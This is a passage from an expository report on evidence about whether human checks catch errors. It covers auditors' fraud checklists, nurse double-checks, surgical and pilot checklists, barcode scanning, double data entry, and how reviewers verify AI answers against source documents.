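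Asare and Wright (2004) tested a later generation of tools on 69 auditors, using the case of a company that regulators had pursued for fraud. Some auditors received a standard checklist of risk factors, arranged by the categories of the auditing standard then in force. Some received a standard audit programme to adapt, while others designed their tests from scratch. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme planned tests that were less likely to expose the fraud.

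They also found that auditors who rated the risk higher were keener to consult a fraud specialist but did not plan more effective tests. An auditor could therefore recognise the risk of fraud and still run tests that would miss it. Unlike Pincus's experiment, this one used only a fraud case, which is a weakness because an auditor who distrusted every client would have scored well.

A list may narrow attention for several reasons. If the honest answers to 40 questions are four "yes" and 36 "no", the page looks reassuring even if the four include a chief executive who overrides the accountants and pays himself on reported profit. The list gives these the same size of box as minor points and leaves the auditor to weigh them. An auditor who has answered all 40 questions may also feel that she has finished looking, while one with a blank page has to ask herself how this particular company could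 cheat. And a dishonest manager who knows the standard list can avoid whatever it covers.

Other decision aids have helped auditors. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997) gave 96 auditors a checklist, a statistical model, an interactive expert system or no aid. Those given the expert system, which took them through the evidence and a dialogue about the result, distinguished best between high-risk and low-risk cases and chose audit work that fitted their assessments more consistently. Bedard and Graham (2002) found that auditors identified more risk factors, particularly for riskier clients, when the wording of a form directed them towards what might be wrong than when it was positive.

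Breaking a judgment into parts has had mixed results. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004) asked some auditors to assess management's attitude, opportunities and incentives separately before judging the overall risk of fraud. This made them more sensitive to evidence about opportunities and incentives when it pointed to a low risk, but not when it pointed to a high risk, when greater sensitivity would have been most useful.

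The better aids helped auditors combine evidence or directed them to look for problems, whereas the weaker ones mainly recorded that the auditors had considered each item. In all these experiments, auditors judged a risk on paper, with no real client to question. The experiments also concern fraud, where someone is trying to hide the answer and the warning signs are ambiguous. So they are weaker evidence against a short checklist for payments, where "Does the amount match the invoice?" has a definite answer, or against the checklists that surgeons and pilots use to make sure they haven't skipped a step.

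### Accountable for the process or the outcome

An organisation can require reviewers to explain what they examined and why they approved it (process accountability), or hold them accountable only for whether they were right (outcome accountability). In experiments by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), people who expected to justify their procedure made better-calibrated judgments, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Outcome accountability alone did not improve calibration.

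Judging reviews by their outcomes is a problem in practice because most careful reviews find nothing. Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart (2016) asked experienced auditors to evaluate a staff member who had investigated a suspicious inconsistency. The auditors rated her lower when the investigation found no error than when it found one, even though the decision to investigate was equally reasonable. Staff who expect this treatment have a reason to leave inconsistencies alone. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, lists pressures on audit teams that include tight budgets, tight deadlines and evaluation systems that may unintentionally discourage scepticism.

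Process accountability has limits too. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that it improved judgments when each piece of information counted separately towards the answer, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on another. Checking the quantity, price and discount on an invoice is closer to the first kind of task, while judging whether a set of accounts is fraudulent is closer to the second, because a sudden rise in sales means something different at a company that is about to borrow money. Reviewers who must explain how they reached a decision may also do whatever is easiest to explain, such as completing the standard checklist.

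Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias by having students monitor a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission than the others. Accountability for getting the right result can therefore help, at least among students in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows every correct answer. In a payments department, management may never learn that a reviewer approved a wrong invoice, so it can hardly hold her accountable unless it tests her with invoices it already knows are wrong.

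Holding reviewers accountable for their process requires evidence of what they examined. A manager who asks only whether each file has a signature makes reviewers accountable only for signing it. An auditor can hold them accountable for examining the file by asking which bill explained April's $72,000.

### Accountants who work with AI

Auditors can also distrust good advice from software, which is the opposite of automation bias. Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. Auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist, especially if the estimate rested on fairly objective inputs. If an audit firm only makes its staff more sceptical of AI, they could therefore dismiss some errors that the software correctly found.

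*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, the November 2026 preprint that warns against verification becoming a formality, proposes a procedure meant to avoid both problems. The accountant first records her own estimate, evidence and confidence before seeing the AI's answer. The AI then shows its conclusion, with a link to the source of each claim and a list of the information it lacks. She answers written questions about whether she agrees, what evidence she or the AI missed, and where her reasoning differs from the AI's. Finally, she signs a conclusion that addresses every claim she challenged.

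An invented loan portfolio in the paper shows what such a record could add to a signature. The loans total 1,000,000, the assumed chance of default is 3%, and the lender would lose 40% of the amount on a default:

1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12,000

The sum is right, but nobody has established whether the economic forecasts behind it are adequate or whether each loan is in the correct risk category. The record therefore includes the 12,000 as a calculation, but no conclusion about how much the lender should set aside.

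The procedure is a proposal, and its testing so far has been narrow. In one exercise, two people used the paper's scheme to classify 20 invented cases. They agreed on the stage of work in all 20 and on the type of thinking required in 18. In another, software searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. It ranked the correct page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. An extra filter meant to improve the search made no difference. Finding the right page is also easier than confirming that a particular table cell on that page supports a claim.

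Further tests on made-up records checked whether the software rejects steps completed in the wrong order or records with missing parts. The software can detect whether a required explanation is missing, but not whether the explanation is good. None of the tests measured whether accountants made better decisions, caught more errors or rejected good advice less often.

The paper outlines a trial that would begin to answer this question by comparing four groups of accountants. One group would work alone, one would see AI advice, one would also have to verify that advice, and one would verify it and then be able to challenge the AI and receive a reply. The trial could measure the effect of required verification. But because every accountant would record an estimate before seeing any advice, it would take another experiment to establish whether doing so helps accountants notice the AI's mistakes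 or makes them stick to their own.

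## Do required double-checks and checklists catch errors?

A second checker helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Hospitals have required double-checks for decades, and researchers have watched nurses do them and planted errors to see who finds them. Surgeons and pilots use checklists, and data clerks sometimes type everything twice.

### Why independence matters

Suppose two people each miss a share m of errors, and their misses have correlation r. The share of errors that both miss is:

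m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the share both would miss if their mistakes were unrelated, and the second is the extra share they miss because the same errors tend to escape them both. If each misses 20%:

| Correlation r | Errors that both miss | Share of the first person's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

A manager who assumes that two such clerks will let through four wrong payments in 100 may therefore get 12.

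Two checkers' errors can be correlated even if they never speak, because the same noise or confusing drug label can mislead both (Pfeiffer, 2020). The correlation is probably higher in a primed check. If one nurse holds out a syringe and says "five milligrams of morphine", the other looks for a five and the word morphine. The formula also treats m as fixed, although people may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too.

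### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied this practice at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded what the nurses gave and how they checked it. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts to find errors.

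Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. The policy detailed the steps, included a flow chart, and told nurses not to share information that might influence the second check. Nurses checked independently for 36 doses (1.0%). For 92.5%, they shared such information, which primed the second check, and for the remaining 6.5% the check was incomplete or missing. An audit that only counted second signatures would have shown almost perfect compliance with the policy.

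The required checks had no significant link with errors. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. These counts included departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions, and one dose could contain several errors. After the researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a figure below 1 means that double-checked doses were less likely to contain an error. The data are compatible with a useful reduction or with none, partly because so few doses went without a check. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether independence helps.

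The policy let nurses decide whether to double-check another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines. They asked for a double-check on 416, and those doses were less likely to contain an error (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). All but seven of these checks were primed or otherwise not independent, so if they did prevent errors, priming alone cannot explain why the required checks showed no benefit.

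But the difference may reflect selection in which nurses asked for a check and when. Nurses asked more often when they were not multitasking, and they probably make fewer mistakes then even without a check. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but they could not adjust for how cautious each nurse was. Selection could also have hidden some of the benefit, if nurses asked for help with the doses they found hardest. Or colleagues may check more carefully when a nurse has a doubt than when they are doing one of many checks that policy requires that day.

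Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, which cost about A$2.7 million a year.

### Why nurses skip or prime the check

English hospitals often require double-checks to be independent without explaining what that involves. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 hospital organisations. All of them required double-checks for at least some medicines, and 63% said the check must be independent, but only 26% explained how to do it or why independence matters. In a survey answered by 48 medication safety officers, 4% thought staff always followed the policy and 33% chose "some of the time". One officer complained that nurses ask a colleague "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask what the drug is.

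The Sydney policy was clear, so clearer wording would not solve this by itself. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks and what hospitals have done about it. Interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague made checks less likely. Junior nurses hesitated to ask senior ones for a check, for fear of annoying them or seeming to doubt their expertise. Nurses also skipped the most demanding steps. At a British children's hospital, they completed 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time but independently checked dose calculations in only 30% of cases. Repeating the calculation is re-performance, and it is the step most likely to expose a wrong dose that looks normal on the label.

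Attempts to improve adherence had very different results. An American rehabilitation unit gave nurses stickers to sign after checking insulin, along with training and posters, and recorded double-checks rose from 35% to 72%. A Malaysian intensive care unit for newborns tried lectures, feedback, posters and a written procedure, but covert observers then found that second checks of dose calculations had fallen from 79% to 5%. The unit's researchers attributed the fall mainly to nurses having no free colleague or not wanting to interrupt one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the American unit counted signatures while the Malaysian observers watched whether anyone did the calculation.

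Staff at an American children's hospital never had a second person verify infusion pump settings at first, but later did so 90% of the time. The hospital adjusted its approach over 24 rounds of trials and built the check into a pause that the team already took before each procedure. The second person caught four programming errors before they reached a child. Those four catches are better evidence that the check catches errors than the 90% rate is, although nobody knows how many errors both people missed.

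Hospital staff interviewed for *Double checking medicines* said that deference to authority, a reduced sense of responsibility, checking without much thought and lack of time remain problems even when a second nurse is available. Double-checks can have uses besides catching errors. A second nurse can deter a colleague from stealing opioids, and Halligan and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt reassured by sharing the responsibility. A hospital could reasonably keep the second signature for controlled drugs to deter theft, without claiming that it catches wrong doses.

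### Planted errors

Simulations can show what checkers miss, because the researchers know where the errors are. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), Appelbaum, Clarke and colleagues filmed 15 teams of two doctors and two nurses treating a mannequin of a critically ill baby. The teams made errors in 52 of the 180 doses they gave. In 29 cases, somebody had made the mistake before the double-check, so the check could have stopped it. In 14 of those 29, the nurses checked the step with the error and did not notice it. In the other 15, the check did not cover the step with the error.

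These figures do not give a detection rate, because the researchers counted only errors that reached the mannequin, not those a double-check had stopped. They do show failures at two steps, comparing the right item and noticing the mismatch. Someone can read the right page and still compare the wrong item. In the most dangerous case, a nurse read the dose for a different drug on the line above, and the team prepared 160 mg of an anaesthetic per injection instead of 32 mg.

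*Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital as they prepared morphine for an invented patient. The trainers had planted four errors: a wristband that did not match the medical record, a drug in the wrong strength or form, an expired bottle and a documented allergy. Between 55% and 63% of pairs caught each error. The hospital requires an independent double-check for opioids, but the median pair completed only one of its seven elements. Nearly half the pairs checked the dose, while fewer than a third checked the patient's identity. The staff all knew they were in a safety exercise, so they may do worse on an ordinary shift.

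Experiments that compare one nurse with two are better evidence of what the second nurse adds. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient, with either one or both nurses checking the drugs. Every double-checking pair noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with about half of the single checkers. But only seven of 21 double-checking pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with two of 22 single checkers. To notice a wrong dose, a nurse has to calculate the right one, whereas she can notice a wrong vial by reading its label.

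The largest such experiment required paired nurses to check independently of each other. Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026), in *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair worked under both single and double checking, in random order. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of planted errors and pairs caught 77.7%, but pairs took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

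The improvement is smaller than two unrelated checks would produce. Nurses checking alone missed 33.7% of errors, so pairs with uncorrelated misses would have missed 11.4% (0.337²). They actually missed 22.3%. If each nurse was as careful in a pair as alone, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.5:

0.114 + r × 0.337 × 0.663 = 0.223, so r ≈ 0.49

However, the researchers found signs of social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Loafing could account for the whole shortfall, because if two nurses each missed 47% of errors and their misses were uncorrelated, both would miss about 22% of errors. Loafing and correlated misses probably both contributed.

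| | Errors caught alone | Errors caught by independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses with under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The lower figure for early-career pairs could be due to chance. If it is real, the nurses must have become less careful when paired. Correlation between their errors cannot explain it, because even at r = 1 a pair does as well as one of its members would alone.

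### Should hospitals keep the rule?

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She writes that nurses in the simulation were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure seems to describe each nurse within a pair, since pairs as a whole caught more errors than nurses working alone. She also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. This is encouraging, but serious drug errors are rare enough that data from one unit could easily fail to show a small increase.

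*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2020) found insufficient evidence that double-checks reduce errors or harm. Only three of the studies in the review were of good quality, and their results did not agree. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should go on using independent checks selectively.

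Both sides want fewer checks, but they disagree over whether the hospital or the nurse at the bedside should choose them. A nurse knows when she is unsure, but she will not ask for help with a mistake she is confident about. The Sydney results support leaving the choice to nurses only if selection does not explain them. A planned English trial should provide better evidence. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year programme that will develop a safe way for one nurse to check alone, then introduce it to groups of staff at different times to test whether it cuts costs without increasing harm to patients.

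### Naming the error to look for

The instructions on a checklist can matter as much as who completes it. Researchers in Toronto gave ten chemotherapy nurses two versions of a checklist for double-checking infusion pumps, and planted errors in a simulated clinic. The old version had a general instruction at the top about the patient's armband, while the new one had a separate item for comparing the name and number on the armband with the drug label. Nurses caught three of 20 wrong-patient errors with the old list and 16 of 20 with the new.

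The new checklist also told nurses to stop and ask whether the order made sense, given everything they knew, but this had no effect. The experiment included 30 chances to catch a clinically wrong order, and nurses missed all of them, whichever checklist they used. Auditors' fraud checklists have a similar weakness, because fraud, like a clinically wrong order, is hard to reduce to items that someone can compare.

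An attempt to make the check more independent failed too. On the ward, nurses had been looking at the prescription before copying down the pump's settings, so they knew what to expect. The researchers rearranged the checklist so that nurses read the pump first, but detection of programming errors did not improve. They concluded that the change had only moved the problem to a later step, when the nurse compared her own notes with the prescription and could still see what she expected to see.

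### Surgical checklists

The evidence for surgical checklists is stronger, but it includes a well-known disappointment. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist at hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the planned operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

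The study compared about 3,700 patients before the checklist with about 4,000 after it. It had no comparison hospitals, so other changes could have contributed to the fall in deaths. Besides catching errors, the checklist prompts people to give a drug they might have forgotten and gets the team talking before an emergency, so the fall in deaths doesn't measure how many mistakes the checklist exposed.

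From 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publicly report how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

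In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon and patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the hospitals had probably not really used the checklist. He pointed out that ticking the boxes is easy, while changing how a team works takes training and more than three months. Other defenders said the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. This is a fair objection, because the study's confidence interval for deaths included a reduction of up to 20% in the odds. The interval excluded anything close to the halving in the WHO study, but Ontario's death rate was already lower than the WHO hospitals achieved with the checklist, which left less room for improvement.

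Leape's explanation is plausible, but it could be used to excuse any failure unless someone observes what teams do. Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. Records there showed that teams completed the part of the checklist before the first cut in 100% of operations, but the observed teams completed an average of about four of its 13 items. Pickering and colleagues (2013) observed nearly 300 operations at five English hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87% of them, but communicated all the required information in only just over half of those pauses. They attempted the final pause in 9% of operations.

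Outcomes also seem to depend on whether teams complete the checklist. Van Klei and colleagues (2012) found that patients at a Dutch hospital had less than half the odds of dying if their team completed the whole list, while a partly completed list had no clear benefit. As with the voluntary double-checks in Sydney, selection is a problem, because a team is most likely to skip items when a patient is bleeding heavily, and that patient is more likely to die even if the team completes the list.

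In a better-designed study, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the WHO checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, so that departments still waiting for it served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Together with the Ontario results, this suggests that the checklist can help where a hospital puts effort into introducing it, and that requiring hospitals to report its use does not guarantee that effort.

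### Pilots who answer without looking

Surgeons took the idea of using checklists partly from aviation. Airline pilots typically set their switches from memory in a fixed order, and then one pilot reads the checklist aloud while the other confirms each item. This second step should catch anything they forgot.

Dismukes and Berman (2010) sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists and 391 were lapses in monitoring, such as failing to call out an altitude. The crews caught fewer than one in five deviations. Part of the problem is that most deviations had no consequences, so a pilot who skips an item and lands safely has no reason to change.

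Pilots sometimes answered "set" without looking at the switch, or looked and saw what they expected to see. A pilot who has moved the same lever on thousands of flights can easily mistake a memory of moving it on an earlier flight for a memory of moving it on this one. Dismukes and Berman attributed these errors more to how attention and habit work than to indifference. They recommended that pilots slow down and point to or touch each item as they check it. Touching a switch makes it harder to answer from memory, though it doesn't prove that the pilot has read the switch's position.

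### When a machine makes the comparison

With barcode scanning, software does part of the check. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medicine, and the software compares them with the prescription and warns of any mismatch. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses in the Netherlands told researchers such systems handle five of the seven steps in their double-check.

Poon and colleagues (2010) observed about 14,000 doses at a large Boston hospital, on units with and without scanning. Errors other than late or early doses occurred in 11.5% of doses without scanning and 6.8% with it, and the rate of potentially harmful errors of this kind fell by about half. The hospital did not assign units at random, and it introduced an electronic medication record at the same time, so scanning may not explain the whole reduction. Still, observers saw fewer errors with scanning, while the required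 double-checks in Sydney showed no clear reduction.

People can still bypass the scanner. Koppel and colleagues (2008) found 15 kinds of workaround at five hospitals. Nurses stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorframes and their own equipment, and scanned those instead of the wristband. The log then shows a successful match between the prescription and the patient, even though the nurse may not have been with that patient. Many nurses had practical reasons for the workarounds, including wet or chewed wristbands, labels that would not scan, flat batteries and poor wireless connections. Nurses also overrode software warnings for about 10% of medicines.

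Van der Veen and colleagues (2018) observed nearly 5,800 doses at four Dutch hospitals that used barcode scanning. Nurses departed from the scanning procedure for about two thirds of doses, and the odds of an error were about three times as high when they did. Some of this difference may arise because certain unusual medicines both fail to scan and are difficult to prepare. Fixing printers and batteries may therefore prevent more errors than only disciplining nurses for using the wrong barcode.

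### Looking again or typing again

The clearest test of re-performance comes from data entry. Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to one of three methods for typing 30 sheets of data into a computer. One group typed the data once. Another typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper. A third typed everything twice, and software flagged any differences between the two versions.

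Students who checked by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed everything twice, and were not significantly more accurate than those who did not check at all. Nearly all the remaining errors were plausible values within the allowed range, so a simple automated test for missing or impossible numbers would not have found them. In later experiments, Barchard and colleagues found that double entry also caught more errors than reading the data aloud to a partner, a method much like the one most nurses in Sydney used.

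A hypothetical example shows why the gap can be so large. Suppose a clerk types 10,000 values and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. To catch the errors by eye, she has to notice each one among 9,900 correct values, and she can get tired or see what she expects to see. If she types everything again instead, software can compare the two versions and flag every difference. If her slips are unrelated, she will mistype only about one of those 100 values again, and the software will miss it only if she types the same wrong value both times.

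Double entry is more accurate but takes longer, because the clerk has to type everything twice and then resolve about 200 mismatches, half of which come from mistakes in the second round. It also can't catch errors in the paper itself, or a badly written 7 that the clerk reads as a 1 both times, because the two versions will agree.

### Checking a machine's output

A reviewer who sees a proposed payment before she opens the invoice makes a primed check, much like a nurse who hears the dose before reading the label. The closest equivalent of double entry is blind re-entry, which the data entry experiments support for amounts, dates and account numbers. The Toronto result suggests that software should compare the two values, because a person comparing them by eye can make the same mistake.

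A person's errors may be less correlated with a machine's than two nurses' errors are with each other. Software doesn't tire towards the end of a shift, and a clerk is unlikely to confuse the same characters as a program that reads scanned invoices. But an ambiguous contract can mislead both, and their errors become more correlated if the reviewer sees the machine's answer first. A second run of the same AI model isn't much of an independent check either, since it may well repeat the first run's mistake. None of the studies above measured these correlations, so an organisation would have to measure them on its own documents.

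The detection rates do not apply to human review of automated decisions. Planted errors were common in the simulations, with 640 chances to catch one across 1,160 doses, while a payment clerk may see a hundred correct proposals before a wrong one. A clerk checking software also doesn't face the social pressure that may make a junior nurse hesitate to contradict a senior colleague, although the clerk may still trust the software more than her own judgment.

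Whether a check catches an error depends most on the type of error. Scanning and double entry work when two values should be identical, but they help little when software summarising a lease omits or misunderstands a clause. Similarly, the nurses in Toronto found most of the wrong armbands but none of the wrong treatments. A specific question about amendments to the lease can help, but whoever writes it has to anticipate the omission.

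## Do reviewers look at the underlying records, and does it help?

People usually don't open the sources behind an AI answer when doing so is optional. They open them much more often when the documents are on the same screen and their task is to judge the answer. Most of the research concerns chatbots, fact-checking and puzzles, so its percentages don't apply directly to a clerk approving payments.

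### When opening a source is optional

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates question nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judge whether the answers were accurate. The answers came with references that students could hover over for a preview or click to open. The researchers did not mention the references. The rates of hovering and clicking were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Students were still satisfied, mostly rating the answers above 4 out of 5, even on chatbots with less accurate references.

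Twelve students are a very small sample, and a question about why leaves change colour in autumn gives them little reason to worry about a wrong answer. Mouse tracking also doesn't record when a student reads a source's name without moving the cursor to it. But larger experiments have found similar behaviour. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links an AI system gave them, and one in which the rate was about 7% for health questions.

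People describe themselves as more careful than these click rates suggest. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time. Another 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. The survey and the click rates are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in 20 can truthfully say she checks some of them, and she may use a search engine instead of the chatbot's references. One interviewee said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush, because of the extra work. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they check the record will therefore learn little about how often they do.

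### Documents on the same screen

Warren, Sun and colleagues gave 208 paid online participants eight claims each, taken from professional fact-checking websites. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. The same page had two evidence documents in boxes that opened with a click. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Of the 208, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

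Several differences could explain why these participants looked at so much more than the students did. A chatbot's link leads to another website, where the reader has to find the relevant passage, and ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. The fact-checkers had two documents, which the researchers had already chosen, and never had to leave the page. They were also told to imagine that they were about to release their assessments, which made judging the AI the purpose of the task. In an early version, people only had to decide whether the claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers did not compare layouts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from putting the documents on the page.

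The researchers randomly assigned participants to see different explanations. Of those who saw only the verdict and the certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% or 57% of those who also saw a written explanation, depending on its type. Some people apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for the documents. Those who saw explanations were not measurably more likely to accept wrong verdicts. But these explanations quoted or summarised the documents, and the researchers had edited some of the explanations, so vaguer ones might do more harm.

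People who trusted the AI more were less likely to say they had used the evidence. The correlation was modest (−0.29), but it suggests that trusting a system makes reviewers less likely to use the material that could show it was wrong.

### Whether seeing the record improves decisions

All participants in the fact-checking study had access to the documents. They used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, so they could often tell right verdicts from wrong ones. But the study can't show how much the documents helped, because it had no comparison group without access to them.

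They also declined to use about 27% of the right verdicts. The researchers made half of the verdicts wrong, far more than most organisations would tolerate. If reviewers behaved the same way with 10,000 outputs, 1% of them wrong, they would hold back about 64 wrong outputs and 2,600 right ones, or roughly 41 right outputs for each wrong one. In practice, they would probably learn that the software is usually right and hold back fewer of both.

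Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did have a comparison group. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, asked paid raters to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI system had already researched the sentences online. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where this system had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. They split the raters into ten groups. One group had no assistance, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work.

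| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no assistance |

Showing raters only the evidence raised their accuracy by eight percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, there was a small gain that could be chance, and no sign of harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the search results, without the selected quotations, did no better than those who had no assistance.

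All the raters, including those with no assistance, could search the web. The experiment therefore measured how much raters benefit when someone else finds the evidence and lays it out, rather than how much they benefit from having evidence at all. Many organisations face a similar choice, since their reviewers can usually reach the record if they make the effort.

The benefit did not last once the raters had more practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate. A clerk who checks payments every day resembles the practised raters more than the new ones. But practice probably helped those raters by making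 them better at finding and judging sources on the open web, and it won't help a clerk find a purchase order in a system she can't log into.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that accepting wrong AI advice is often a choice rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. They borrow from behavioural economics the idea that people weigh a task's effort against its rewards, often without realising it, so a person checks an AI's answer when the expected benefit to her exceeds the effort.

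In five experiments, 731 online participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. On the largest mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve unaided, the drawn route made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. On smaller mazes it made no clear difference, since participants could solve them almost as easily as they could check the route. Explanations that were easier to check, such as a drawn line rather than a written list of turns, reduced mistaken acceptance more. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

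A path through a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone who follows it into a wall knows it is wrong. An easier explanation may help less with a prediction about a job applicant, because no record can show whether the prediction is correct.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1% of proposed payments are wrong, and a missed error costs the reviewer an average of 60 minutes of her own time in explanations and corrections. If a check always finds the error, each check is worth this much to her:

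0.01 × 60 minutes = 0.6 minutes

If the check takes three minutes, the reviewer spends five times as long on it as she can expect it to save her, so she skips it. But if the organisation loses the equivalent of 600 minutes of work to each missed error, including money it never recovers, the same check saves it an expected six minutes, so it wants the check done. Over 1,000 payments, the reviewer would spend 50 hours on checks to save herself ten hours of trouble, while the organisation would save the equivalent of 100 hours.

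The 60 minutes is an average across all the errors she misses, whether or not anyone traces them back to her. For instance, someone might trace one in five of these errors to her, and she might lose five hours each time. Tracing a larger share would then give her more reason to check, even if she still lost five hours for each traced error.

| Situation | Value of a check to the reviewer | Time it takes | Worth it for her? |
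|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment, 1% chance of error | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes | No |
| Payment looks odd, and she puts the chance of error at 10% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes |
| Ordinary payment, every missed error traced to her at a cost of five hours | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | Only just |
| Ordinary payment, with the right passage already on screen | 0.6 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Yes |
| The same screen, but better software with a 0.1% chance of error | 0.06 minutes | 0.5 minutes | No |

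The reviewer acts on her own estimate of the risk, so she checks payments that look odd and passes those that look normal. This is a sensible use of her time, but an error that looks normal will usually get past her. The last row shows that she has less reason to check as software improves. With one error in 1,000, even a half-minute check is no longer worth her time, although a check of up to 0.6 minutes is still worthwhile for the organisation.

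Reviewers don't explicitly make this calculation, and many check because they consider it their job. The account predicts which changes will lead to more checking better than it predicts exactly when a person will stop. It also covers only the decision to make an effort. At Citibank, three people looked at the Revlon payment but approved it because they misunderstood the screen.

### Bringing the record to the reviewer

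If effort is the obstacle, a designer can reduce it by putting the exact passage from the record beside the field it supports. The people Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed preferred quoted excerpts tied to particular claims over bare links, because a link left them to find the relevant part themselves.

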